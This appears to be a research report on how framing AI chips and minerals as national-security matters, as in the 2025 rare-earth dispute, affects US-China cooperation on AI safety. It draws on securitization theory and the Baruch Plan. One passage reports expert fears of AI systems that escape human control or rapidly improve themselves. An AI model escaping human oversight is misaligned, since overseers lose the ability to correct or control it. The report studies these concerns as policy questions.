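# Securitized AI Supply Chains and Safety Cooperation Between Rival States

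## What it means to securitize a supply chain, and what safety cooperation consists of

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on a supply chain of refined minerals, chipmaking machines, chips, memory, and data centres. No country controls all of it. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, each depend on parts of the chain that the other, or one of the other's partners, could cut off. Both governments now describe those parts as matters of national security, and sometimes of national survival. International relations researchers call this change securitization, the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics.

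The two countries also share a problem, because an AI system built in one can do damage in the other. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give such cross-border harm as one reason for rivals to work together on AI safety, the effort to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of human control. Talk of survival may make that work harder, but its effect is hard to isolate because governments that talk this way about each other usually have other reasons not to cooperate.

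### The five elements of securitization

The concept of securitization comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of researchers around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. In the 1990s, scholars were arguing about how far "security" should extend beyond armies and borders, and Buzan and Wæver asked instead how a problem becomes a security problem. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory, uses the example of road traffic, which kills far more people each year than terrorism. Most societies take the road deaths as given, while governments after September 2001 invoked terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war.

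Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the standard version of securitization theory in a 1998 book. A securitizing actor, usually someone in authority such as a minister, declares that there is an existential threat to a referent object, meaning something with a claim to survive. The referent object can be a state, an economy, an industry or a nation's identity. If an audience accepts the claim, the actor can take extraordinary measures that the ordinary rules would not have allowed. Until then, the declaration is only a securitizing move, which may fail.

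China's 2025 rare-earth controls, as officials in Washington described them, contain all five elements. Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which are essential for the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. In April 2025 Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of them. In October it announced further controls, which *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, described as the strictest such controls to date. *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), from Global Rift, notes that the October controls applied for the first time to goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths.

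The securitizing actors were President Donald Trump, his trade representative Jamieson Greer and his Treasury secretary Scott Bessent. Greer described the threat at a press conference on 15 October, according to a transcript accompanying Buyside Digest's *Bessent Floats Longer Tariff Truce for China Rare Earth Delay*. He said that any product containing more than 0.1 per cent Chinese minerals would need Beijing's approval before a sale, even a phone made in South Korea and sold in Australia, and that AI systems would also be affected. He called this a "global supply-chain power grab", according to The Express Tribune's *US officials blast China's actions on rare earths* (2025). Bessent named a referent object larger than the United States when he said that Beijing had "pointed a bazooka" at the supply chains and industry of "the entire free world" (Fortune, 2025). The extraordinary measures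 Trump threatened were an extra 100 per cent tariff on all Chinese goods and curbs on the export of "any and all critical software", as Magnier reported for the *South China Morning Post*. Bessent added that the episode proved the president needed emergency powers over tariffs.

The audience is harder to identify. In *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka distinguish an audience's moral support from a formal mandate, such as a vote in a legislature. Tony Blair took Britain into the Iraq war in 2003 with Parliament's mandate but without the public's support. In the rare-earth case, Greer said that America's allies shared his view, but the formal mandate was less secure. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the 1977 emergency-powers act does not authorise tariffs, as Hickey (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Rules Against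 Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*. The emergencies before the court concerned drug trafficking and trade deficits, not rare earths, but the ruling also barred the use of the act that Bessent had defended.

A more ordinary route was still available under a 1962 trade law. In January 2026 Trump had acted under that law, accepting his commerce secretary's finding that imports of processed critical minerals threaten to impair national security. His proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Processed Critical Minerals and Their Derivative Products* (2026), names AI and data centres among the sources of rising demand. It orders negotiations with other countries and imposes no tariffs.

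On a strict reading, then, Washington made a securitizing move and got partial acceptance. Greer and Bessent said they did not want to escalate, and the affair ended in a bargain. After Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea, Beijing suspended the October controls for a year, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licences remain in force. Beijing never accepted Washington's account. NDTV's *Rare Earths Tensions Rise As US, China Trade Barbs* (2025) records that Chinese state media published a seven-point rebuttal and that the government maintained it had given notice beforehand. Greer denied that China had given notice.

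Acceptance is hard to measure even in calmer cases. Some researchers take a change of policy as the sign of it, but Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka point out that policies change by degrees. It is safer to ask what a court, a legislature or an ally did than whether anyone was convinced.

### From the mine to the data centre

A dispute over a 0.1 per cent mineral content is easier to understand in the context of the whole supply chain. Refining, rather than mining, is the tightest bottleneck at the start of that chain. The United States mines more rare-earth oxides than any country except China, but it still has to send them abroad for processing and buy them back, according to the proclamation in the Federal Register. Gallium, a metal that chipmakers need, is a by-product of aluminium ores, and Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts China's share of primary production at about 99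 per cent. Beijing banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. It has since suspended some of its restrictions on minerals bound for the US, currently until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

Materials firms turn purified silicon into wafers, the discs that carry the chips, and make photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that take the circuit pattern. Japanese companies are prominent in both, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Engineers design the chip with specialised software, and lithography machines then print the design onto the wafer with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes machines that use it.

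The logic chips that come out of this process do the calculating. They need fast memory beside them, known as high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging held back production of AI chips in late 2024, and memory did so from 2025. Factories build the finished chips into servers, which go into data centres. Electricity can limit data centres, since a new power plant in the United States waits about five years for a grid connection.

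Byrappa, Buzna and Kováts, in *Pax Silica*, a study of the American-led supply-chain alliance of the same name, find that China leads at both ends of the chain, minerals and final assembly, and in older types of chip. The United States and its partners lead in most of the stages in between.

| Step | Leading suppliers | Government best placed to block it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mineral refining | China: about 99% of primary gallium, 90% of rare-earth processing | China | Akimitsu |
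| Wafers and photoresists | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | Japan | *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* |
| Chip design and design software | American firms; three firms hold 74% of design software | United States | Byrappa and colleagues; Akimitsu |
| Chipmaking equipment | ASML (all EUV machines); Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | Netherlands, United States, Japan | Akimitsu; *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* |
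| Fabrication of advanced logic | TSMC, with 69.9% of all contract chipmaking in 2025 | Taiwan | Byrappa and colleagues |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Epoch AI |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | Taiwan | Akimitsu |
| Electronics assembly | China, with over a third of world electronics output | China | Byrappa and colleagues |
| Data centres | Three cloud companies hold 63% of the market | The host country | Akimitsu |

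Akimitsu measures how concentrated each of these steps is with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of all suppliers' percentage market shares. A lone supplier scores 10,000, and American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Use of the leading AI models scores about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, advanced packaging and rare-earth processing 8,100 each, gallium 9,804, and EUV lithography 10,000. The most concentrated inputs make up so little of the final product's cost that a price rise barely matters to the buyer. The danger is losing the input altogether, which helps explain why officials speak of survival when discussing an obscure metal but not cloud contracts. Akimitsu also finds that the concentration in minerals comes mostly from where countries built refineries rather than from geology, so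 it can change, though new refineries take time to build.

The table's third column is a simplification, because a government can sometimes block a step that takes place in another country. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung, a South Korean company, shipped about seven million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, for some $1.4 billion. New American restrictions then effectively closed the Chinese market.

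The instrument in that case was an export control, a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or requires a licence to do so. Some controls apply to particular products and others to particular customers. The best-known American list of customers is the Entity List, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016) describe as a register of foreign businesses, research institutions, government bodies and individuals that exporters may supply with specified items only under licence. Under the bureau's rules, officials can add an organisation only if specific facts give them reasonable cause to believe that it takes part in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Because the list can include research institutions and controls can cover technical knowledge, these rules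 can affect conversations between scientists as well as shipments of chips.

### What rivals do when they cooperate on safety

Bucknall and colleagues divide cooperation into coordination and collaboration. Coordination means parties acknowledge a shared view, or pursue a common goal separately and in parallel. Collaboration means they pursue the goal jointly. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed common aims for AI without any joint effort to reach them. Their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes.

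In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. This is coordination by these definitions, because each side made the same promise and neither had to show the other anything. The wider literature has no settled usage for these words, and some cases don't fit the definitions neatly. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, which was neither a parallel promise nor joint work.

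Diplomats also sort talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks involve only officials, such as the American and Chinese delegations that met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Track 2 talks involve only private experts, such as academics and company researchers, who can speak more freely because what they say commits nobody. Track 1.5 talks bring officials and private experts together. The tracks describe who takes part and not what they do, so governments may only issue parallel statements while scientists from the same two countries write papers together. Bucknall and colleagues found roughly that pattern between the United States and China, with a good deal of academic cooperation, some in industry, and much less between governments.

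### A testable question

Room for cooperation means how much of all this two rivals can do at a given time. Four indicators make it observable:

- Participants: who may take part. Room shrinks when a government bars a laboratory, refuses visas, or lets only diplomats attend where engineers used to.
- Topics: what the agenda may include. Two governments may be willing to discuss AI in nuclear command and unwilling to discuss tests of their most capable models.
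- Technical depth: how much detail passes between the sides. The scale runs from general principles, through published methods, to unpublished test results and direct access to each other's systems.
- Survival through a crisis: whether contact continues, or how soon it resumes, after a shock such as new sanctions or a military incident.

The indicators need not move together. A summit can add participants and topics while the technical content thins out.

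The testable question is whether these four indicators fall further when a government presents chips or minerals as a matter of survival than they would have under the rivalry alone.

It is hard to separate the effects of security framing from those of rivalry. The United States and China compete for military and economic advantage, and either would guard its best chips however it described them. Harsh language also tends to come when relations are already getting worse, so a drop in contact after a speech may have the same cause as the speech. The framing is a plausible cause if contact shrinks after the language changes while the balance of chips and arms stays about the same. Another sign would be restrictions spreading to work that wouldn't help a rival's weapons or models, such as a common format for reporting AI accidents. If restrictions instead closely follow the sensitivity of the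 information, and ease when the stakes fall regardless of what officials say, rivalry is enough to explain them. A security framing could also make more cooperation possible if both governments come to fear the same thing.

The rare-earth dispute is a reason not to assume that securitizing a supply chain rules out cooperation between rivals. Fortune reported that Bessent, in the same interview in which he warned of "China versus the world", confirmed that Trump's meeting with Xi was still scheduled. That meeting produced a deal. But a trade ministry can suspend a licensing rule with a short announcement, whereas joint safety work depends on specialists who keep meeting and need permission each time.

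## What the theory predicts about cooperation under a security framing

Securitization theory explains how an issue comes to be treated as a matter of survival. It does not settle how two rivals will then deal with each other, and its concepts support opposite answers. Most predictions about how security framing affects cooperation start from the fact that specialists who need permission for every meeting depend on officials who answer to ministers, legislators and voters.

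### How a security framing could narrow contact

The pessimistic answer is a chain of six steps, each of which would leave its own traces.

Securitization begins when officials name an adversary. A threat, unlike a hazard such as a chip shortage, has someone behind it. US Vice President JD Vance named an adversary when he cautioned European allies against "partnering with such regimes". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) interprets this warning as casting AI as a struggle between democratic and authoritarian government. The paper finds similar language in the major AI companies' comments to the federal government on its planned AI Action Plan, so companies make securitizing moves too. Researchers can observe this step by coding official texts and counting how often they name a country instead of describing a hazard.

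Contact with the rival then becomes politically risky. Vuori's *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, a 2024 book on how Beijing talks about global threats, cites Wæver's comparison of securitization to raising a bet, because a speaker who calls an issue a matter of survival has more to lose afterwards. An official who has said that the nation's survival depends on beating a rival will not want to explain a workshop with the rival's engineers. If this is happening, legislators will attack meetings for taking place rather than for anything said at them, and universities and companies will pull out before any rule requires it.

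The theory predicts that a security framing shifts authority over safety exchanges to security agencies. Their staff answer for leaks but not for accidents that an exchange might have prevented, so they have good reason to refuse one. To check whether authority has shifted, researchers can look at which office leads a delegation and who must approve a visit.

When those agencies are in charge, they keep more information secret. They may start with model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and then withhold lists of past accidents, which is harder to justify on technical grounds.

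Officials may also tie the safety topic to the wider dispute. Vuori draws on studies of European security professionals, who transferred unease about terrorism to migration without arguing that the two were connected. The AI equivalent would be a government that cancels a meeting on testing methods because of a new chip rule. Cancellations that follow events unrelated to safety would suggest that officials are making this link.

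In the last step, the rival responds in kind, which starts the sequence again on the other side. Vuori calls this reverse securitization, in which each government describes the other in the terms the other has used, until the two descriptions match. Similar controls in similar language, issued soon after the first set, would suggest that this is happening. The rebuttal in Chinese state media during the 2025 rare-earth dispute was milder than this, and Vuori treats rebuttal as a way to stop an issue from acquiring security status.

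Wæver objects to drawing the theory as a causal diagram in which certain conditions produce securitization and securitization produces exceptional measures. As Vuori explains, governments can take security measures without calling an issue a security threat, and can call it one without taking the measures. Any step could therefore occur without the next, so evidence for one step, such as a hostile speech, is not evidence for the others.

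### Why the same framing might widen contact

Security status also brings attention and money. Most scholars have written about how securitization limits democratic debate and shuts people out, but *Progressive and Regressive Securitisation* notes that others see benefits, such as getting new items onto the political agenda. AI safety is a technical subject that competes with trade and defence for a president's time, and it is more likely to reach a summit if it is framed as a threat to survival than as a problem of testing standards. On this account, more senior people take part and budgets grow. However, a government can spend all the new money at home rather than on cooperation with its rival.

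A shared threat might also unite rivals. After September 2001 the United States presented terrorism as a danger to everyone, and Vuori finds that competitors and even enemies joined in, although the wars that followed went badly and exposed the limits of American power. For AI, the theory predicts that contact will grow once the US and Chinese governments name the same danger. Some of the conditions for this exist. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by leading technical and policy figures in both countries. Experts on each side worried about artificial general intelligence, about an "intelligence explosion" in which AI rapidly improves itself, and about systems that escape human control. But these statements are weak evidence of what either government will do.

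Controls can also serve as bargaining leverage. A government can trade away restrictions it has imposed, as Beijing did when it suspended its October 2025 rare-earth rules after Trump met Xi. If such a deal includes safety talks, a hard line on chips could lead to more of those talks. Both this mechanism and the pessimistic chain tie safety to a largely separate dispute, but they predict different outcomes. If controls work as leverage, contact should rise when they are lifted, whereas the pessimistic chain predicts that contact stops whenever trade talks go wrong. Both could be true of the same two countries in different years.

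### Threats to the nation and threats to humanity

For a common danger to unite rivals, the referent object (the thing to be protected) must shift from one state to something both belong to. Buzan and Wæver examined such cases in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). Their school had concentrated on states and similar groups because these easily cast each other as threats, and because a speaker who claims to protect the whole world struggles to find an audience. They placed macrosecuritizations between the level of the single state and that of the whole system. Macrosecuritizations group many smaller security issues under one heading and often rank them. Their four candidates were the Cold War, opposition to nuclear weapons, climate change and the war on terror.

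Scale alone does not make a framing cooperative. Vuori sets out the four kinds of universal claim that Buzan and Wæver distinguished:

- an ideology that promises a better life to everyone, such as Marxism;
- a doctrine that gives one group superior rights, such as Nazism;
- a defence of existing international institutions, such as state sovereignty;
- a warning of physical danger to humanity or the planet, such as nuclear war or a pandemic.

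A warning of physical danger gives rivals the most obvious reason to work together. The Cold War was also a macrosecuritization, yet it organised much of world politics around a division. Bessent's appeal to "the entire free world" during the rare-earth dispute resembles the Cold War framing because it leaves China out.

Even a sincere claim made on humanity's behalf has few formal powers behind it. Many states have laws that give officials extra powers once they declare a national emergency, but Vuori points out that an international declaration of a climate emergency mostly recognises that the danger exists and is serious.

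The political scientist Nathan Sears examined the contest between the two framings in his doctoral dissertation, which he defended in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023). According to the abstract, reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he asked why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action against dangers to the whole species, a pattern he called "macrosecuritization failure". In his account, the great powers decide between them whether to act, because no world government speaks for humanity. They may reach a consensus if they come to see humanity as the thing under threat, but if each sees the other as a threat to its own nation, they put national power first and fear "the Other" more than the common danger.

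In Sears's account, which framing wins depends on how stable the distribution of power is, how strong the domestic groups promoting each framing are, and what political leaders believe about the threats. He applied this argument to atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. In an earlier article, *Existential security* (2020), Sears warned that treating such dangers as matters of national security could make them worse.

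### The Baruch Plan

The atomic case is the best documented of the three, and it also concerned a supply chain. In January 1946, five months after the United States used two atomic bombs against Japan, the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of keeping the technology peaceful. Two months later, a group of American consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, finished a plan known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the plan would have given a UN authority ownership of the world's uranium mining and refining and of all production of bomb material. The authority would have spread its plants across many countries so that no state would be left exposed if the scheme collapsed.

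President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American position, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), contains both of the framings that Sears describes. Baruch told his "Fellow Citizens of the World" to choose between "World Peace or World Destruction". He also said that a country needed a guarantee of safety before it gave up "any winning weapons". Under his plan, no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation, and the United States would disclose the most important information only after the treaty took effect.

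The order of the steps favoured Washington. The new authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium and thorium. On paper this applied to everyone, but Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, argued that it would hurt the Soviet Union. He said the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and Washington was asking them to give up both before it decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call the arrangement a hidden American veto, since the United States could withdraw early having given up very little.

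Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a proposal to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. It kept the veto and left punishment to each country's own laws. Neither side expected the other to accept. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it had in its own plan, and that both it and Moscow were negotiating for propaganda. Kihss (1946) reported in the *New York Herald Tribune* that the commission adopted the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council stopped it from going further. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, records that both bomb programmes continued throughout.

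Some of this fits Sears's account well. Baruch's terms for acting on humanity's behalf depended on national guarantees. Los Alamos National Laboratory reports that Truman refused to give up American weapons without an assurance that the Soviet Union could not build its own. Other parts fit badly, especially the timing, since Stalin ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, shows that in November 1946 his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed that Moscow accept permanent international inspection, and Stalin agreed. The change was a response to American criticism in the UN debate, and the bomb programme continued. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up a Soviet bomb.

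On the American side, too, interests sometimes changed first. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, began as a hawk and accepted international control late in 1945, after he found that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. His support later varied with how flexible he thought the Soviets were and how much progress he thought the United States was making in weapons. His experience in the negotiations also counts against the leverage prediction, at least for 1945, because the United States had a powerful bargaining chip in the bomb and got little for it.

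Two steps in the pessimistic chain did not go as predicted. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 created a civilian commission, so authority did not pass wholly to soldiers. But the scientists put so much effort into winning civilian control that they had less left for international control. Secrecy did not simply widen either. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, supported publishing a semi-technical account of it days after Hiroshima, partly to define what people could safely discuss. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. Because they wanted civilians in charge, opponents of secrecy then accused the military of giving too much away.

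Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the Baruch Plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each probably have been enough to produce it. They list five changes that might have saved international control. Four concern power and interests, such as equal military strength or a Soviet Union content with junior status. The fifth, leaders who feared an arms race far more than the real ones did, concerns perception. They also treat the episode as a single observation, with thin evidence from the Soviet side. Writing in 2021, they thought relations between the great powers had been much more zero-sum in the 1940s than they were at the time of writing. The Baruch Plan was a very hard case for cooperation, so its failure is poor evidence about how framing affects cooperation where the underlying conflict is milder.

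Baruch's speech also illustrates another objection to Sears. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt that an appeal to humanity is neutral, because somebody has to decide what humanity needs and which emergency measures will protect it. A dominant power can present its own interests as everyone's. Molotov made a similar charge in October 1946, when he called the plan a device for keeping the American monopoly. Hobson and Corry add that the language of security developed around sovereign states and reflects their habits of thought, including the division into us and them. They also want to distinguish threats, which imply a direct line to harm, from risks, which are conditions that make future harm possible. Treating the two as the same could justify emergency measures against almost anything.

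If they are right, replacing "the nation" with "humanity" in a speech will not be enough to get a rival to negotiate. *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) reaches a related conclusion from a position much closer to Sears's. Lewis-Jones wants states to put the survival of the species first, but argues that they will do so only when they see it as part of their own national security. On this view the two framings can be compatible, and the practical task is to persuade each government that the common danger would destroy it too.

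*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears but focuses on time rather than enemies. When the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it endangered humanity or called for extraordinary measures. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of atomic energy, or even a world government, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was plain, armies and alliances had organised themselves around the weapon, which made it hard to remove. Leaders also believed that nuclear weapons made major wars rarer, though far worse if one came. That trade-off looks tolerable to leaders who are in office for only a few years, because most of the risk falls on later generations. The article extends the argument to climate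 engineering and, more tentatively, to AI. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, also connect such failures to ideas about time, since to accept a warning of extinction people must think of humanity's future as something that could end. On either explanation, a government could neglect a remote danger even if it got on well with every other great power.

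### Relative gains and conflict of interest

Two older ideas explain failed cooperation without giving language much of a role. The first is relative gains, the claim that states avoid deals that help the other side more, even when they would benefit themselves. A simple formula expresses it:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here U is how much a state values a deal, V is its own gain, W is its rival's gain, and k measures how much it minds the gap between them. Suppose an exchange of testing methods gives the United States a gain of 3 and China a gain of 5. If the United States doesn't care about the gap, k is 0 and the deal is worth 3 to it. If k is 2, the deal is worth minus 1 and the United States refuses. An exchange of accident reports that gives each side a gain of 2 is worth 2 to each, however large k is.

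Bucknall and colleagues note that some people regard cooperation with a rival on AI safety as an unacceptable risk to national security. They argue that the danger depends on the subject, and specifically on whether the work would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm. A government that accepted this argument would stop some exchanges and keep others.

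The pessimistic chain leads to a different prediction, which can be shown by adding a term to the formula. If being seen with the rival does political damage, c, then U = V − k(W − V) − c. Once c exceeds 2, the states stop sharing accident reports too, although neither side gains an advantage from them. The loss of low-risk exchanges that favour neither side is therefore the best sign that framing has an effect relative gains cannot explain. The two explanations are not fully separate, because hostile language may also raise k by making war seem more likely. In that case framing works through relative gains, and it makes little sense to ask which of the two is responsible.

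The other idea is plain conflict of interest, in which a deal leaves at least one side worse off than no deal. V is negative, which explains a refusal without any comparison of gains. Zaidi and Dafoe find such a conflict at the centre of the 1946 talks. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to an enemy that already had the bomb, and the Soviets could tolerate only inspections too weak to reassure anyone. On this account, leaders talk of survival because they already have a conflict, and gentler language would not change their refusal.

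Versions of the same conflict arise in AI, since checking how a rival trains its models could reveal how to copy them. But many safety topics involve no inspection, so there is less reason to assume a conflict of interest over them.

### Evidence that could separate the accounts

Framing and rivalry are especially hard to separate in Sears's theory because the distribution of power helps determine which framing wins. Adjusting for rivalry in a statistical study has limited value, since researchers often measure rivalry partly by what governments say about each other. Failed talks can also lead to harsher language, as leaders try to explain the failure.

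According to E-International Relations, securitization scholars have not produced a coherent methodology. Uchaev and Kvartalnov complain that the literature neglects unsuccessful cases, and a researcher who studies only issues that acquired security status has nothing to compare them with. The reasoning also becomes circular if a researcher infers from failed cooperation that the national framing "won", because then no outcome could disprove the theory. Researchers can avoid this by coding the framing from documents written before anyone knew the outcome.

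A more promising design compares topics within one pair of countries. The general rivalry between Washington and Beijing is the same on any given day for chip exports, model testing and accident reporting. A researcher could record contact on each topic before and after a securitizing move, and check whether contact fell on low-risk topics as well as sensitive ones. Researchers could also study changes of leader, which can suddenly alter the language a government uses about AI.

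Experiments can isolate the effect of wording, because researchers can assign different wordings at random and hold everything else constant. However, the participants are usually members of the public rather than the people who approve laboratory visits. Archives show what officials told each other in private, as Stalin's cables do for 1946, but they tend to open long after the decision.

| Account | What should happen | What would count against it |
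|---|---|---|
| Framing narrows contact | Even low-risk exchanges with equal benefits stop | Such exchanges continue as hostile language rises |
| Security status brings attention and money | More senior people take part, and joint work gets funding | The money goes only to national programmes |
| A shared threat unites rivals | Contact grows after both governments name the same danger | Both name it and contact stays flat |
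| Controls work as leverage | Contact grows when governments trade controls away | Controls ease and contact does not change |
| Relative gains | Lopsided exchanges stop and even ones survive | Both stop together |
| Conflict of interest | Contact follows the material stakes, whatever the language | Contact changes with the language while the stakes hold steady |
| Technological lock-in | Cooperation stays weak while the harm looks remote, even between friendly states | Governments act together early, before the harm is clear |

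## How governments have described chips and minerals

Governments seldom write into law that their survival depends on chips or minerals. They use their most dramatic language about inputs they have to buy from others, and drier legal terms when they restrict inputs they control. In 2025 American officials compared China's rare-earth rules to a bazooka, while the American rules that keep advanced chips from China refer to military uses, human rights and foreign policy. Researchers need to know which texts contain survival language before they can test whether it limits contact between rivals.

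### Threat and risk in American texts on AI

There is a detailed count of official language about AI in general, but not about its supply chain. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 25 American "speech acts", meaning texts and statements from people or bodies with the authority to shape debate. These came from government institutions, technical organisations and experts, and the press (CNN and The New York Times). For government documents, they searched departmental websites for texts that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They then tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "risk" and "adversary", starting with a list drawn from securitization theory and adding more after a first reading.

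The codes separate threat framing from risk framing, a distinction that Hobson and Corry also draw. Threat framing justifies exceptional measures, such as secrecy, while risk framing justifies precautions, such as safety margins. A text with neither framing belongs to ordinary politics, where governments weigh an issue against other priorities.

Risk was much the commoner word. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied the code "risk" 1,135 times, against 383 for "threat" and 255 for "adversary". Their counts for the other common codes, and for how often these appeared together with the language of risk or threat, were as follows:

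| Code | Times used | With "risk" | With "threat" | With "catastrophic" | With "adversary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1,367 | 145 | 90 | 29 | 25 |
| Control | 659 | 106 | 14 | 41 | 13 |
| Militarization | 575 | 27 | 11 | 0 | 18 |
| Regulation | 457 | 66 | 7 | 19 | 1 |
| Protection | 388 | 27 | 20 | 2 | 5 |
| Impact | 293 | 45 | 4 | 12 | 9 |

After adjusting for how often each code occurs, "threat" appears with "security" almost twice as often as "risk" does, and "risk" appears with "regulation" about three times as often as "threat" does. "Regulation" and "adversary" appear together only once, so these texts rarely discuss an opponent and rules for AI together.

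The framing varied with the institution. In President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" accounts for 20.32 per cent of all codings and "militarization" for 1.60 per cent. In the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, the figures are 3.34 and 10.67 per cent, and the text refers to China 696 times. "Militarization" accounts for 43.7 per cent of codings in a 2020 report from the Congressional Research Service, which briefs legislators. Two of the 25 texts used neither framing. One of them, a 2024 State Department statement, mentions no adversary and no object in need of protection.

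Technical organisations mostly presented AI as a danger to humanity. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, framed AI as a risk in its statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice. The Center for AI Safety framed it as a threat in its one-sentence warning about extinction. The exceptions include *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and Project 2025, a conservative policy programme. Both put the nation first and treat China as the opponent.

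Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an institution's mandate explains much of the split between threat and risk framing, and suggest that the party in power may matter too. Most of the threat-framed documents date from Trump's first term and most of the risk-framed ones from Biden's presidency, but they call this pattern inconclusive, and one of Trump's 2020 orders is framed more in terms of risk. The chip controls support the mandate explanation, because Biden's administration issued both the risk-framed order of 2023 and the chip rules of October 2022, which the Commerce Department based mainly on the danger from China's military.

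The study is small and uses only American texts. It pools the counts, so a few long reports can dominate them, and it reports no check on whether a second coder would tag the passages the same way. It also did not measure cooperation. Its conclusion that risk framing suits cooperation better rests on theory and examples, and some of the examples count against it. For instance, a government that forces its AI companies to guard their model weights against China also keeps those weights from terrorists. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells themselves conclude that the choice of referent object matters less than how a government frames the threat and what it then does.

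### Washington names China, Beijing names dependence

In *Küresel Teknoloji Liderliği Rekabetinde Yarı İletkenler*, known in English as *The Securitization of Semiconductors*, Yıldız (2026) applies securitization theory to chips and covers both countries. Yıldız finds that American officials have openly treated China as the danger since the National Security Strategy of 2017. The strongest wording Yıldız cites is in a 2019 executive order on information technology, where Trump declared that foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in such products was an "unusual and extraordinary threat". Whatever he thought of the danger, Trump legally needed that phrase because it is the condition for using the 1977 emergency-powers act.

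In China, by contrast, Xi Jinping has called reliance on technology that others control the "greatest hidden danger" and described innovation as the "main battlefield" of international competition. Yıldız notes that Chinese officials avoid naming the United States as the threat and instead blame dependence on foreign technology. A series of articles from the education ministry identified 35 "stranglehold" technologies that China could not make well enough or in sufficient quantity at home, including six in the chip supply chain.

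The Chinese government responded mostly with money, starting a state investment fund for chips in 2014 with $21.8 billion and adding $30 billion in 2019 and $47.5 billion in 2024. It aimed for China to be 70 per cent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2025, but in 2024 the country was 13.6 per cent self-sufficient in chipmaking equipment.

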